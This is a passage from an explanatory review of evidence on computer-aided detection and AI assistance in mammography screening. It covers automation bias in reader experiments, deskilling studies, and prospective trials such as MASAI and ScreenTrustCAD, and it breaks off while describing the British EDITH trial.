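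Levman recommends instead counting the cancers a clinic finds in the first year or screening round after it installs CAD. In the example, that number rises by 12.5%. The seven facilities in the 2007 study had used CAD for an average of 18 months, so their figures approximate this measure. Their detection rate rose by about 1%, which is evidence against a large gain, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a gain of 12.5%.

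If CAD finds cancers earlier, there should be fewer advanced ones, and there is some evidence of this. In a 2013 study of Medicare patients, which AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* describes, Fenton and colleagues found that women screened with CAD had slightly higher odds of stage I cancer (1.06) and slightly lower odds of stages II to IV (0.92). These women also had more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ and more follow-up tests, but their rate of invasive cancer was no different. The shift in stage is small, and clinics that bought CAD may have differed in other ways, but this result best fits Levman's account.

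### Half a million digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues set out to answer the complaints about small numbers, old film images and inexperienced users. They compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
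| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year of a normal result, per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in ductal carcinoma in situ was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of finding a cancer with CAD were 0.99 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.15).

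Levman's argument weakens the evidence from equal detection rates. Many of these women had probably been screened with CAD the year before, so any cancers it helped find early would already be gone. This objection applies less to the last row of the table. If CAD had helped radiologists catch cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within the year, that number should have been lower with CAD, but it was slightly higher. The study could still have missed a benefit if CAD helped only with slow cancers that the next screen would have found anyway.

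Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without. They found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, so the objection to Fenton's first study does not apply here.

This result is still not strong evidence that CAD made radiologists miss cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 225 cancers at the study's cancer rate. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Some radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without it, so the women and the equipment may have differed. Lehman and colleagues say radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases, and they advise caution. Their main models also left out breast density, which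 makes cancers harder to see and was missing from 40% of the records of mammograms read without CAD.

### How the comparator changes the verdict

These studies of similar software point in different directions largely because they compared it with different things.

| CAD compared with | Cancers found per 1,000, comparator and CAD | Recall rate, comparator and CAD |
|---|---|---|
| The same radiologist just before seeing the marks (Texas) | 3.2 and 3.8 | 6.5% and 7.7% |
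| The same seven facilities before they adopted CAD | 4.15 and 4.20 | 10.1% and 13.2% |
| Digital mammograms read without CAD in the same years | 4.1 and 4.1 | 9.1% and 8.7% |
| Two readers (Charlotte) | 4.46 and 4.20 | 11.9% and 10.6% |
| Two readers (England) | 7.06 and 7.02 | 3.4% and 3.9% |

The detection rates in different rows are not comparable, since the women and the screening intervals differed. Within a row, the meaning of a tie depends on the comparison. A programme might save a radiologist's time if one reader with CAD matches two readers, but a clinic gains nothing from buying CAD if that reader only matches one reader alone. A British service that uses two readers and an American clinic that uses one could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions from the same results.

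Neither kind of tie gives any information about T − A, because a radiologist read every mammogram in all five comparisons and the software's marks were never scored as final decisions.

### Why the projected gain did not appear

False marks are part of the explanation. Azavedo and colleagues give a figure of about 400 false marks for every correct one, and most correct marks fall on cancers the radiologist has already seen. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which CAD reveals one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women and makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

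This would explain why correct marks mostly failed to produce recalls in the DMIST reader study. It does not explain the false alarms in the 2007 study, because a radiologist who ignored every mark would recall the same women as before CAD. The radiologists at those seven facilities must have acted on some marks, most of them wrong.

The adjusted odds ratio for specificity with CAD, compared with reading without it, was 0.68 in the data from 1998 to 2002, 0.87 in the data up to 2006, and 1.02 in the digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. By the last period the harm had gone, but there was still no benefit. Later radiologists may have learned to ignore CAD's marks. Better software, digital images and different statistical methods may also account for part of the trend.

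A short learning period does not explain the lack of improvement. Fenton and colleagues got similar results when they left out each facility's first three months with CAD, and Lehman and colleagues found no difference when they left out each radiologist's first year.

The type of cancer matters more. CAD's sensitivity for calcifications was 98% to 99%, according to Azavedo and colleagues, but its sensitivity for other signs was 75% to 89% and sometimes as low as 50%. Only 15% to 20% of the cancers found at screening appear as calcifications. Calcifications are a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Diagnoses of this condition were higher with CAD in the 2007, 2013 and 2015 studies, although the 2007 increase could have been due to chance. Diagnoses of invasive cancer were flat or slightly lower in all three.

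So CAD probably changed what radiologists found. The extra diagnoses may not have helped many women, because some of the lesions would never have become dangerous. Levman counts the increase as a benefit, since other lesions do progress and are easier to treat before that happens. Longer follow-up would be needed to show how many of the extra diagnoses were worth making.

Radiologists may also have used CAD against its instructions. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, told Yee that some looked at the marks before the images. Wendie Berg, of the University of Pittsburgh, suspected that radiologists had become complacent and stopped following up subtle masses, which CAD was known to mark poorly. Experiments on prompts make such misuse plausible, and it could explain the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists. But the studies of routine practice could not test this explanation because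 they did not record the order in which radiologists viewed the marks and images. Even if misuse explains the results, it does not show that CAD helped as clinics used it, because T is the performance of radiologists as they actually work. If a product helps only radiologists who follow the instructions, a clinic needs to know how many will follow them.

### The inference that failed

In Burhenne and colleagues' data, the program marked 77% of a set of missed cancers, a finding that nobody has overturned. The projection that CAD would increase detection also assumes that radiologists will notice the correct marks, pick them out from hundreds of false ones, recall the women, and still find the unmarked cancers they would have found alone. The 89 marked cancers amount to 21% of the 427 that the radiologists had found, so if every assumption held, detection should have risen by about a fifth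 when clinics first installed CAD. At the seven facilities it rose by about 1%, and an increase of a fifth is at the very edge of what the facilities' data allow.

Laboratory results similarly failed to carry over to the clinic. The Tuscan study had reported a gain of ten percentage points in sensitivity, but no American study of routine screening found a gain that large. The DMIST reader study, which found almost no gain, came closer to the results in routine screening, but it appeared in 2014, when CAD was already used on most American mammograms.

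None of this shows how well the ImageChecker would have performed alone. The old results also cannot predict T − H for current products, which need their own clinical studies. Google's software, for example, flagged far fewer women in the British test than the early CAD programs marked, and a radiologist has more reason to take a rare flag seriously.

American rules do not clearly require such studies. The FDA moved mammography CAD into a less strictly regulated class in 2020. Its rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires a manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance. It lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies as test methods, but not a comparison of cancers found in routine screening. Under the rule, these devices are not meant to replace a radiologist's review or to be used for triage.

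## Experiments on how readers respond to the software's output

Experiments have tested the CAD projections' assumption that readers still find every cancer they would have found alone. Readers behaved differently when they could see the software's output, even on images where it marked nothing, so T cannot be calculated from H and A.

For cancers, an assisted reader's sensitivity is

T = m × a + (1 − m) × u

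Here m is the share of cancers that the software marks correctly, a is the share of those cancers that assisted readers recall, and u is the share of the other cancers that they recall. A standalone test can measure m, but measuring a and u requires showing readers the output, because both depend on how readers respond to it.

If every correct mark counts as a detection, A equals m. The oversight value for sensitivity is then the misses readers recover minus the correct marks they dismiss, or (1 − m)u − m(1 − a).

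### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how well readers detect cancers that CAD misses. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had interpreted 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker, a CAD system, and had done about equally well both times. CAD had missed too few cancers in that trial to study the effect of its misses, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed. Twenty readers from the trial interpreted the new cases with CAD. Their sensitivity was so low that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, to find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

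| Cancers recalled | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| CAD marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| CAD marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

CAD marked 33% of these cancers. Readers recalled 68% of them without CAD but only 52% with it. Any formula that assumes CAD can only add detections would fail to predict this drop.

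The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random, which weakens the comparison. The group with CAD also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, and recalled slightly fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance accounts for nine points on the unmarked cancers too, the missing marks explain about 16 of the 25 points lost there.

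The readers who used CAD had learned in the trial that the program was sensitive, and some did not notice that it had become much worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful.

Another test from the CAD era, reported by Patient Care, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Doctors detected 82.7% of the cancers that CAD marked when they read without it and 83.1% when they read with it, but the share of unmarked cancers they detected fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. At those rates, CAD would have to mark about 95% of cancers before the gain made up for the loss.

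Newer software has not removed the problem. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial program from Lunit. For the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it.

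Alberdi and colleagues suggested two explanations for such losses. Readers may search less carefully when there are no marks, or they may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the program didn't mark it. The eye tracking gives some support to the first explanation. On the cancers that the program missed, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. In a 2025 experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. But according to Hall (2025), the 12 radiologists had the same sensitivity and specificity on 150 mammograms with and without AI, and a slightly higher AUC with it. A 6% drop in the rate of fixations also seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections,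 so readers probably lost more of them by dismissing things they did see.

Taib and colleagues also found that, on normal mammograms the program had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% when they could see its marks. For one of these mammograms, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the program's marks. The marks carried suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured them. Or the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain some of the lost sensitivity. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed to both the rise in specificity and the loss of sensitivity.

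Software misses were far more common in these test sets than they would be in a clinic, so the overall loss of sensitivity would be much smaller in a clinic. But the cancers that the software misses matter most when deciding whether to remove the reviewer, because they are the only ones a reviewer can detect beyond what the software finds, so any display that lowers u makes the reviewer look less valuable.

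### Following wrong suggestions

Readers may also act on an incorrect mark or rating. Acting on such errors and neglecting unmarked cancers are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow software output even when it is wrong.

Evidence from ordinary prompts is hard to interpret. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, had eight readers use CAD on 10,096 past screening exams, with larger prompts on areas the program scored as more suspicious. In a sample of normal mammograms, readers recalled 7% of those with a prompt and 2% of those without. Among cancers that appeared as masses and had a correct prompt, they recalled 94% when the prompt was large and 71% when it was small. But a mass that gets a high score from the program will often look suspicious to a person too. The readers examined each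 mammogram before they saw the prompts, so these patterns could have appeared even if they had ignored the prompts.

Gilbert and colleagues also argue that missing prompts did not mislead the readers, because the readers recalled 29 of the 193 cancers that had no correct prompt. But the same readers never interpreted these cancers without CAD, so they might have recalled more or fewer without it.

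Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

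| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns of this table come from assisted reading, so neither shows accuracy without AI. The gap between them combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, plus any difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the experiment also measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

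*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a small experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without software. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven of 30 when the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. Thirty readings per group is too few to establish that experience protects readers completely, and other evidence suggests it does not.

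AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. The rate was 42% for the least experienced pair and 30% for the most experienced. These figures indicate how easily wrong advice can sway radiologists. They don't measure how often this happens in practice, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the software was wrong more often than any product on sale should be.

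### Dismissing correct output

Readers also disregard good advice, although overreliance gets most of the attention. The best evidence comes from a chest X-ray study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023. In it, 227 radiologists assessed cases drawn from 324 patients, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

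The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average those estimates got no closer to the correct answer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

That average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, and harmed those who were confidently and usually correctly ruling a condition out. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs:

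log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × the radiologist's own log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Someone who combines the information perfectly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, d was close to 1 but b was below 1, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted the shared evidence twice. The Bayesian model of Amin and colleagues assumes the same double counting.

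People can make both errors at once, even though the two sound contradictory. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 5%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI's prediction rests only on a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, the right answer is still 5%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as fully independent will move to 17%. One who also gives it half the proper weight (b = 0.5) will move to 9%, which is still too high. If the AI has instead found something new, the same half weight moves the radiologist too little.

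Underweighting the AI's output would, on its own, do little harm to the assistance gain. Readers who underweight it adjust in the right direction but not far enough, so they still do at least as well as they would without the AI. But underweighting can make the oversight value negative, as it did with System Y.

### Which readers the software helps

If the software helps some readers and hinders others, a hospital might hope to choose its reviewers accordingly. Povyakalo and colleagues looked for such differences in data from the British CAD trial. They scored each reader's unaided ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less able readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most able readers by 14.5 points (95% confidence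 interval 3.4 to 25.7) on the 15 hardest cancers, only four of which CAD had marked correctly.

The pattern is plausible but less certain than the interval suggests. The researchers set the group boundaries after seeing the results, and they chose the six ablest readers partly by the same unaided readings they then compared with the assisted ones. In any group of 50, some people will do well by luck and then do worse the next time, with or without CAD. The six recalled 40% of the hardest cancers unaided, and the other readers 29%. If that difference had been entirely luck, it alone would have produced a fall of 11 points. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this affected their results, because ability and sensitivity were only weakly related across all 50 readers, but that does not rule out an effect among six people chosen afterwards.

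Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) show how strong this illusion can be in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analysed 140 of the radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment. When they measured unaided skill and the benefit from AI on the same cases, the weaker radiologists appeared to benefit significantly more, but with separate cases for each measurement, the relationship was no longer significant.

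The effect of AI varied among radiologists, from a 1.4-point improvement to a 1.3-point deterioration on an error scale from 0 to 100, where their average error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14. Years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve, and the size of the AI's error on a case was a better predictor.

This seems to conflict with the planted-error experiments, in which experience did help. The reason may be that those experiments counted only responses to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all advice. Experienced radiologists who resist bad suggestions may also resist good ones. If so, choosing senior staff as reviewers would mean fewer errors from accepting wrong advice but more from rejecting correct advice.

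### Loss of skill

All of these effects can appear in a single session. People who work with the software for months may also become worse at the task itself, which would lower H.

This debate began with a finding from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. Across 1,443 procedures, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports these figures and criticises the study's design, and the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also urges caution. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods,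 and the doctors' workload may also have changed.

A Norwegian trial planned in advance found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

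| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range. The two studies counted different growths, so this result does not cleanly refute theirs. The experienced Norwegian doctors also performed only about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, too few to show much about the effect of using it for years. The flat result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret, because they might have been expected to improve with practice.

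The evidence for loss of skill is therefore weak, and it comes from a task unlike reading a still image. Whether skill declines still matters for removal, because some plans, such as Vara's, depend on people being able to take over. If radiologists at a site have lost practice with normal mammograms, the H that the hospital measured years earlier will overstate how well the fallback works.

### Changing when and how readers see the output

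The most common proposal is to have people read the image before they see the software's output. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared this with showing the CAD cues from the start. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms.

In the Milan study, reading the image first made almost no difference. The radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 readings when it appeared after their own first reading, and in 65 of 180 when it appeared before. The results are compatible if reading first makes people search the whole image but doesn't stop them from abandoning a correct conclusion once they learn that the software disagrees.

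Telling readers to examine the films before looking at the software's output is also weaker than enforcing that order. Readers in the British CAD trial were told to do this. Alberdi and colleagues gave their readers the same instructions, and those readers still did badly on the cancers the software had not marked.

Another approach hides the marks until the reader asks about a particular spot. According to Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013), readers detected more malignant masses this way than with ordinary prompts. The approach depends on readers asking, though, and few participants used CAD when Kunar made it optional.

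Explanations might help people recognise bad advice. When Pesapane's team added heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the software, radiologists followed the altered recommendations about half as often. They did so in 32 of 180 readings when the advice came first and 31 of 180 when it came second. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three sessions, after the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice. Practice with the cases, or growing suspicion of the software, could account for some of the improvement.

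The newest proposal is to show radiologists how reliable each prediction is. At a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented a display that sorts predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with an ordinary AI display and at least 93% with the new one. Specificity and AUC did not change significantly. Bahl says that larger reader studies are needed. The display also helps only if the software rates its wrong predictions as uncertain. If it labels a missed cancer a reliable negative, the reviewer has little reason to look again.

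### Judging the reviewer or the arrangement

These experiments affect how a hospital should interpret a low or negative oversight value. In Alberdi and colleagues' set, the average reader with CAD recalled about 8 of the 20 cancers the program had missed, while the average reader without CAD recalled about 11. A hospital that measured only assisted readers would underestimate what a person could recover by reading independently. It could keep that contribution by having someone read without seeing the output, then applying a rule to that person's result and the program's.

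In the chest X-ray experiment, most of the radiologists would have matched the specialists better by simply adopting the AI's predictions. They had useful information of their own but failed to combine it properly with those predictions. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined each radiologist's unaided judgement with the AI's prediction, the AUC rose to 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The AI's advantage over most of the radiologists was therefore not enough reason to remove them. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to an assisted radiologist.

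A reviewer's poor performance with one interface shows that this arrangement adds little, but it doesn't show that human checking necessarily adds little. A hospital also can't justify keeping reviewers by pointing to a better arrangement that nobody has tested. It would have to try independent reading or a different display, on the same cases and with the same software, to tell whether the problem was the reviewer or the way the reviewer was asked to work.

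## Prospective trials that change how many people read each mammogram

Several screening programmes have tried new reading arrangements on women attending routine appointments, mostly to reduce the readers' workload. Double reading and tomosynthesis catch more cancers but multiply the work of reading examinations that are nearly all normal (Raya-Povedano, 2023, *AI in breast cancer screening*). These trials are prospective, meaning that researchers set up the arrangement and then follow the results. The readers' decisions affect real patients, and cancer is as rare as in routine screening, so most of the distortions of reader studies disappear.

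Each of these studies compares two whole workflows, usually some combination of software and readers (T) with two unaided readers (H), rather than comparing the software with a person. The implications for removing reviewers depend on how many people look at each mammogram and who decides whether to recall the patient.

| Study | New arrangement | Fewest people who read a mammogram | Who decides on recall |
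|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Software assigns one or two readers and marks suspicious places | One | Radiologists |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Software reads alongside two radiologists | Two | Radiologists, in a consensus discussion |
| Córdoba, Spain | Two readers, with software as support | Two | Either reader |
| EDITH, Britain | Software reads after one person, or assigns one or two readers | One | At least two people |

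In all four, as in the German PRAIM study, at least one person reads every mammogram before the woman gets a normal result.

### MASAI: one reader for most women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Kristina Lång's team in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. After a few exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. One radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored as lower-risk, and two read those with the highest scores.

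*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports early results from the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, and recalled 2.2% and 2.0% of women, respectively. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false positive. The published rates imply roughly 40 extra recalls and 40 extra cancers found in the AI group, which is far more cancers per extra recall than early CAD achieved in practice.

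The AI group also had 44.3% fewer readings. If nearly every control mammogram was read twice, the AI group averaged about 1.1 readings per woman, so nearly nine in ten women in that group had a single reader.

In MASAI, most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which probably caused some cancers to be missed, but that reader had the software's help, which probably led to others being found. The trial measured only the combined effect. Separating the two effects would have taken at least one more group, such as one in which two radiologists read each mammogram with the software's help. The trial also did not measure A, because a radiologist could overrule the software on every mammogram.

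### What a noninferiority margin allows

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, after two years of follow-up. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

On a conventional test, this result would be reported as "no significant difference", which could mean either that the workflows are equally good or that the trial was too small to tell them apart. A noninferiority trial avoids this ambiguity. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and the new workflow passes only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. Gommers and colleagues used a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20, and the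 new workflow passed narrowly at 1.18.

The margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The data are compatible with anything from about 60 fewer to 32 extra. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new workflow isn't much worse than double reading, but weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

The margin also allows a larger rise in missed cancers than it appears to. Interval cancers that grew after the screen should be about equally common in both groups, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If they made up half of the control group's interval cancers, a 20% rise in the total would mean a 40% rise in the cancers a reader could have caught.

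### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

A workflow can find more cancers and still do women little good, because the detection rate includes overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Women with these cancers have treatment they did not need.

The final MASAI figures show how much this matters. The counts below follow from the rates and sensitivities that Gommers and colleagues published.

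| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, and that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, about 65 of the extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screen. Radiologists would have found some of them at that screen, and those women may have gained from earlier treatment. Other women may have been overdiagnosed. The trial's results so far can't show how many of the 65 were found earlier and how many were overdiagnosed.

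Sensitivity does not solve the problem, because each overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection and raises it. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra detections and would remain even if they were all overdiagnoses.

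Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, the type most often suspected of overdiagnosis. This is only weak evidence that AI did not increase overdiagnosis. Only seven interval cancers in the AI group and four in the control group were in situ, so sensitivity for that type was bound to be close to 100% in both groups, however many harmless lesions the radiologists found.

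Interval cancers are a better guide to harm because most are found through symptoms, and few of those can be overdiagnosed. Their characteristics also matter, and the AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), and fewer outside the slow-growing subtype called luminal A (43 against 59). All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

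To estimate overdiagnosis, researchers would have to follow both groups through later screening rounds. If the software mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screen. If the AI group's total number of cancers remained higher for many years, that would point to overdiagnosis.

### ScreenTrustCAD: software as one of the readers

Dembrower and colleagues tested a different arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, where two radiologists and the software each assessed every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* puts the trial's size at 55,000 women. If at least one of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a similar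 discussion between two radiologists as routine at Karolinska University Hospital.

In this paired design, the researchers counted which cancers each combination of readers had flagged in the same women, rather than dividing the women into groups.

| Who could flag a mammogram | Cancers found after the consensus discussion |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the software | 261 |
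| The software only | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 269 |

The cancer detection ratio for one radiologist plus software compared with two radiologists is 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In MASAI's early results, the interval for the detection ratio was 1.0 to 1.5, although it was based on a similar number of cancers. The paired design is much more precise because it removes chance differences between two groups of women.

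The drawback is that two radiologists still read every woman's mammogram. Eight of the 269 cancers came to the discussion only because the second radiologist had flagged them, and 19 only because the software had. All 27 women had their cancers diagnosed, so nobody can know how many in either group would otherwise have become interval cancers. The trial also can't show how carefully a radiologist would read if the software were the only other reader.

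The row for the software alone does not measure A, because radiologists reviewed the software's flags in the consensus discussion and could dismiss them. The 246 cancers are those that the software flagged and people then agreed to investigate.

Replacing a reader with software also moves some of the work to arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the replacement on 275,900 past cases. The share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Human workload fell by 44.8% if an arbitration counts as one reading, and by 30.0% if it counts as four.

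The effect of replacing a reader with software also depends on which reader it replaces. In the simulation *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced than the first and performed better on every measure of accuracy. The researchers therefore expected fewer cancers to be detected when the software replaced the second reader. A programme that usually gives the second reading to its senior radiologists could miss more cancers than it would expect from an average figure for "one reader plus AI".

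### Córdoba and the examinations that nobody reads

In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied their screening programme in Córdoba. The programme added AI software in March 2021 and kept both readers, so people still read every low-risk examination.

The study therefore measures the effect of giving the software to two readers, not the effect of using fewer readers. Detection rose 55%, from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, about twice the increase in MASAI. The programme did not assign women to the software at random, so differences in the women, the equipment or the time since their last screen could explain part of the rise. Detection and recall rates also do not show whether fewer cancers surfaced later. The same programme did count interval cancers in an earlier trial of tomosynthesis, *Interval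 cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*.

Estimates of what happens when nobody reads low-risk examinations come from simulations instead. The Spanish test that reported 13 missed cancers in 15,987 examinations used old images that people had already read. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a newer simulation by Moshina and colleagues, who ran software on 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the high-risk examinations to radiologists could have cut their reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The women with those cancers were diagnosed on time because people had read their images, but in a real deployment the cancers would have gone on growing.

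### The British EDITH trial

The largest of these trials, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), has only just begun. It will test two AI workflows against double reading in 660,000 women at about 30 British centres, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Official announcements round the number up to nearly 700,000. Fiona Gilbert, one of EDITH's leaders, also led CADET II, the British comparison of two readers with one reader using older CAD.

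Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random, and will run all three workflows on different days. The researchers randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day has the same arrangement:

- **Control:** two people read each mammogram.
- **Software as second reader:** one person reads the mammogram, and the software then looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
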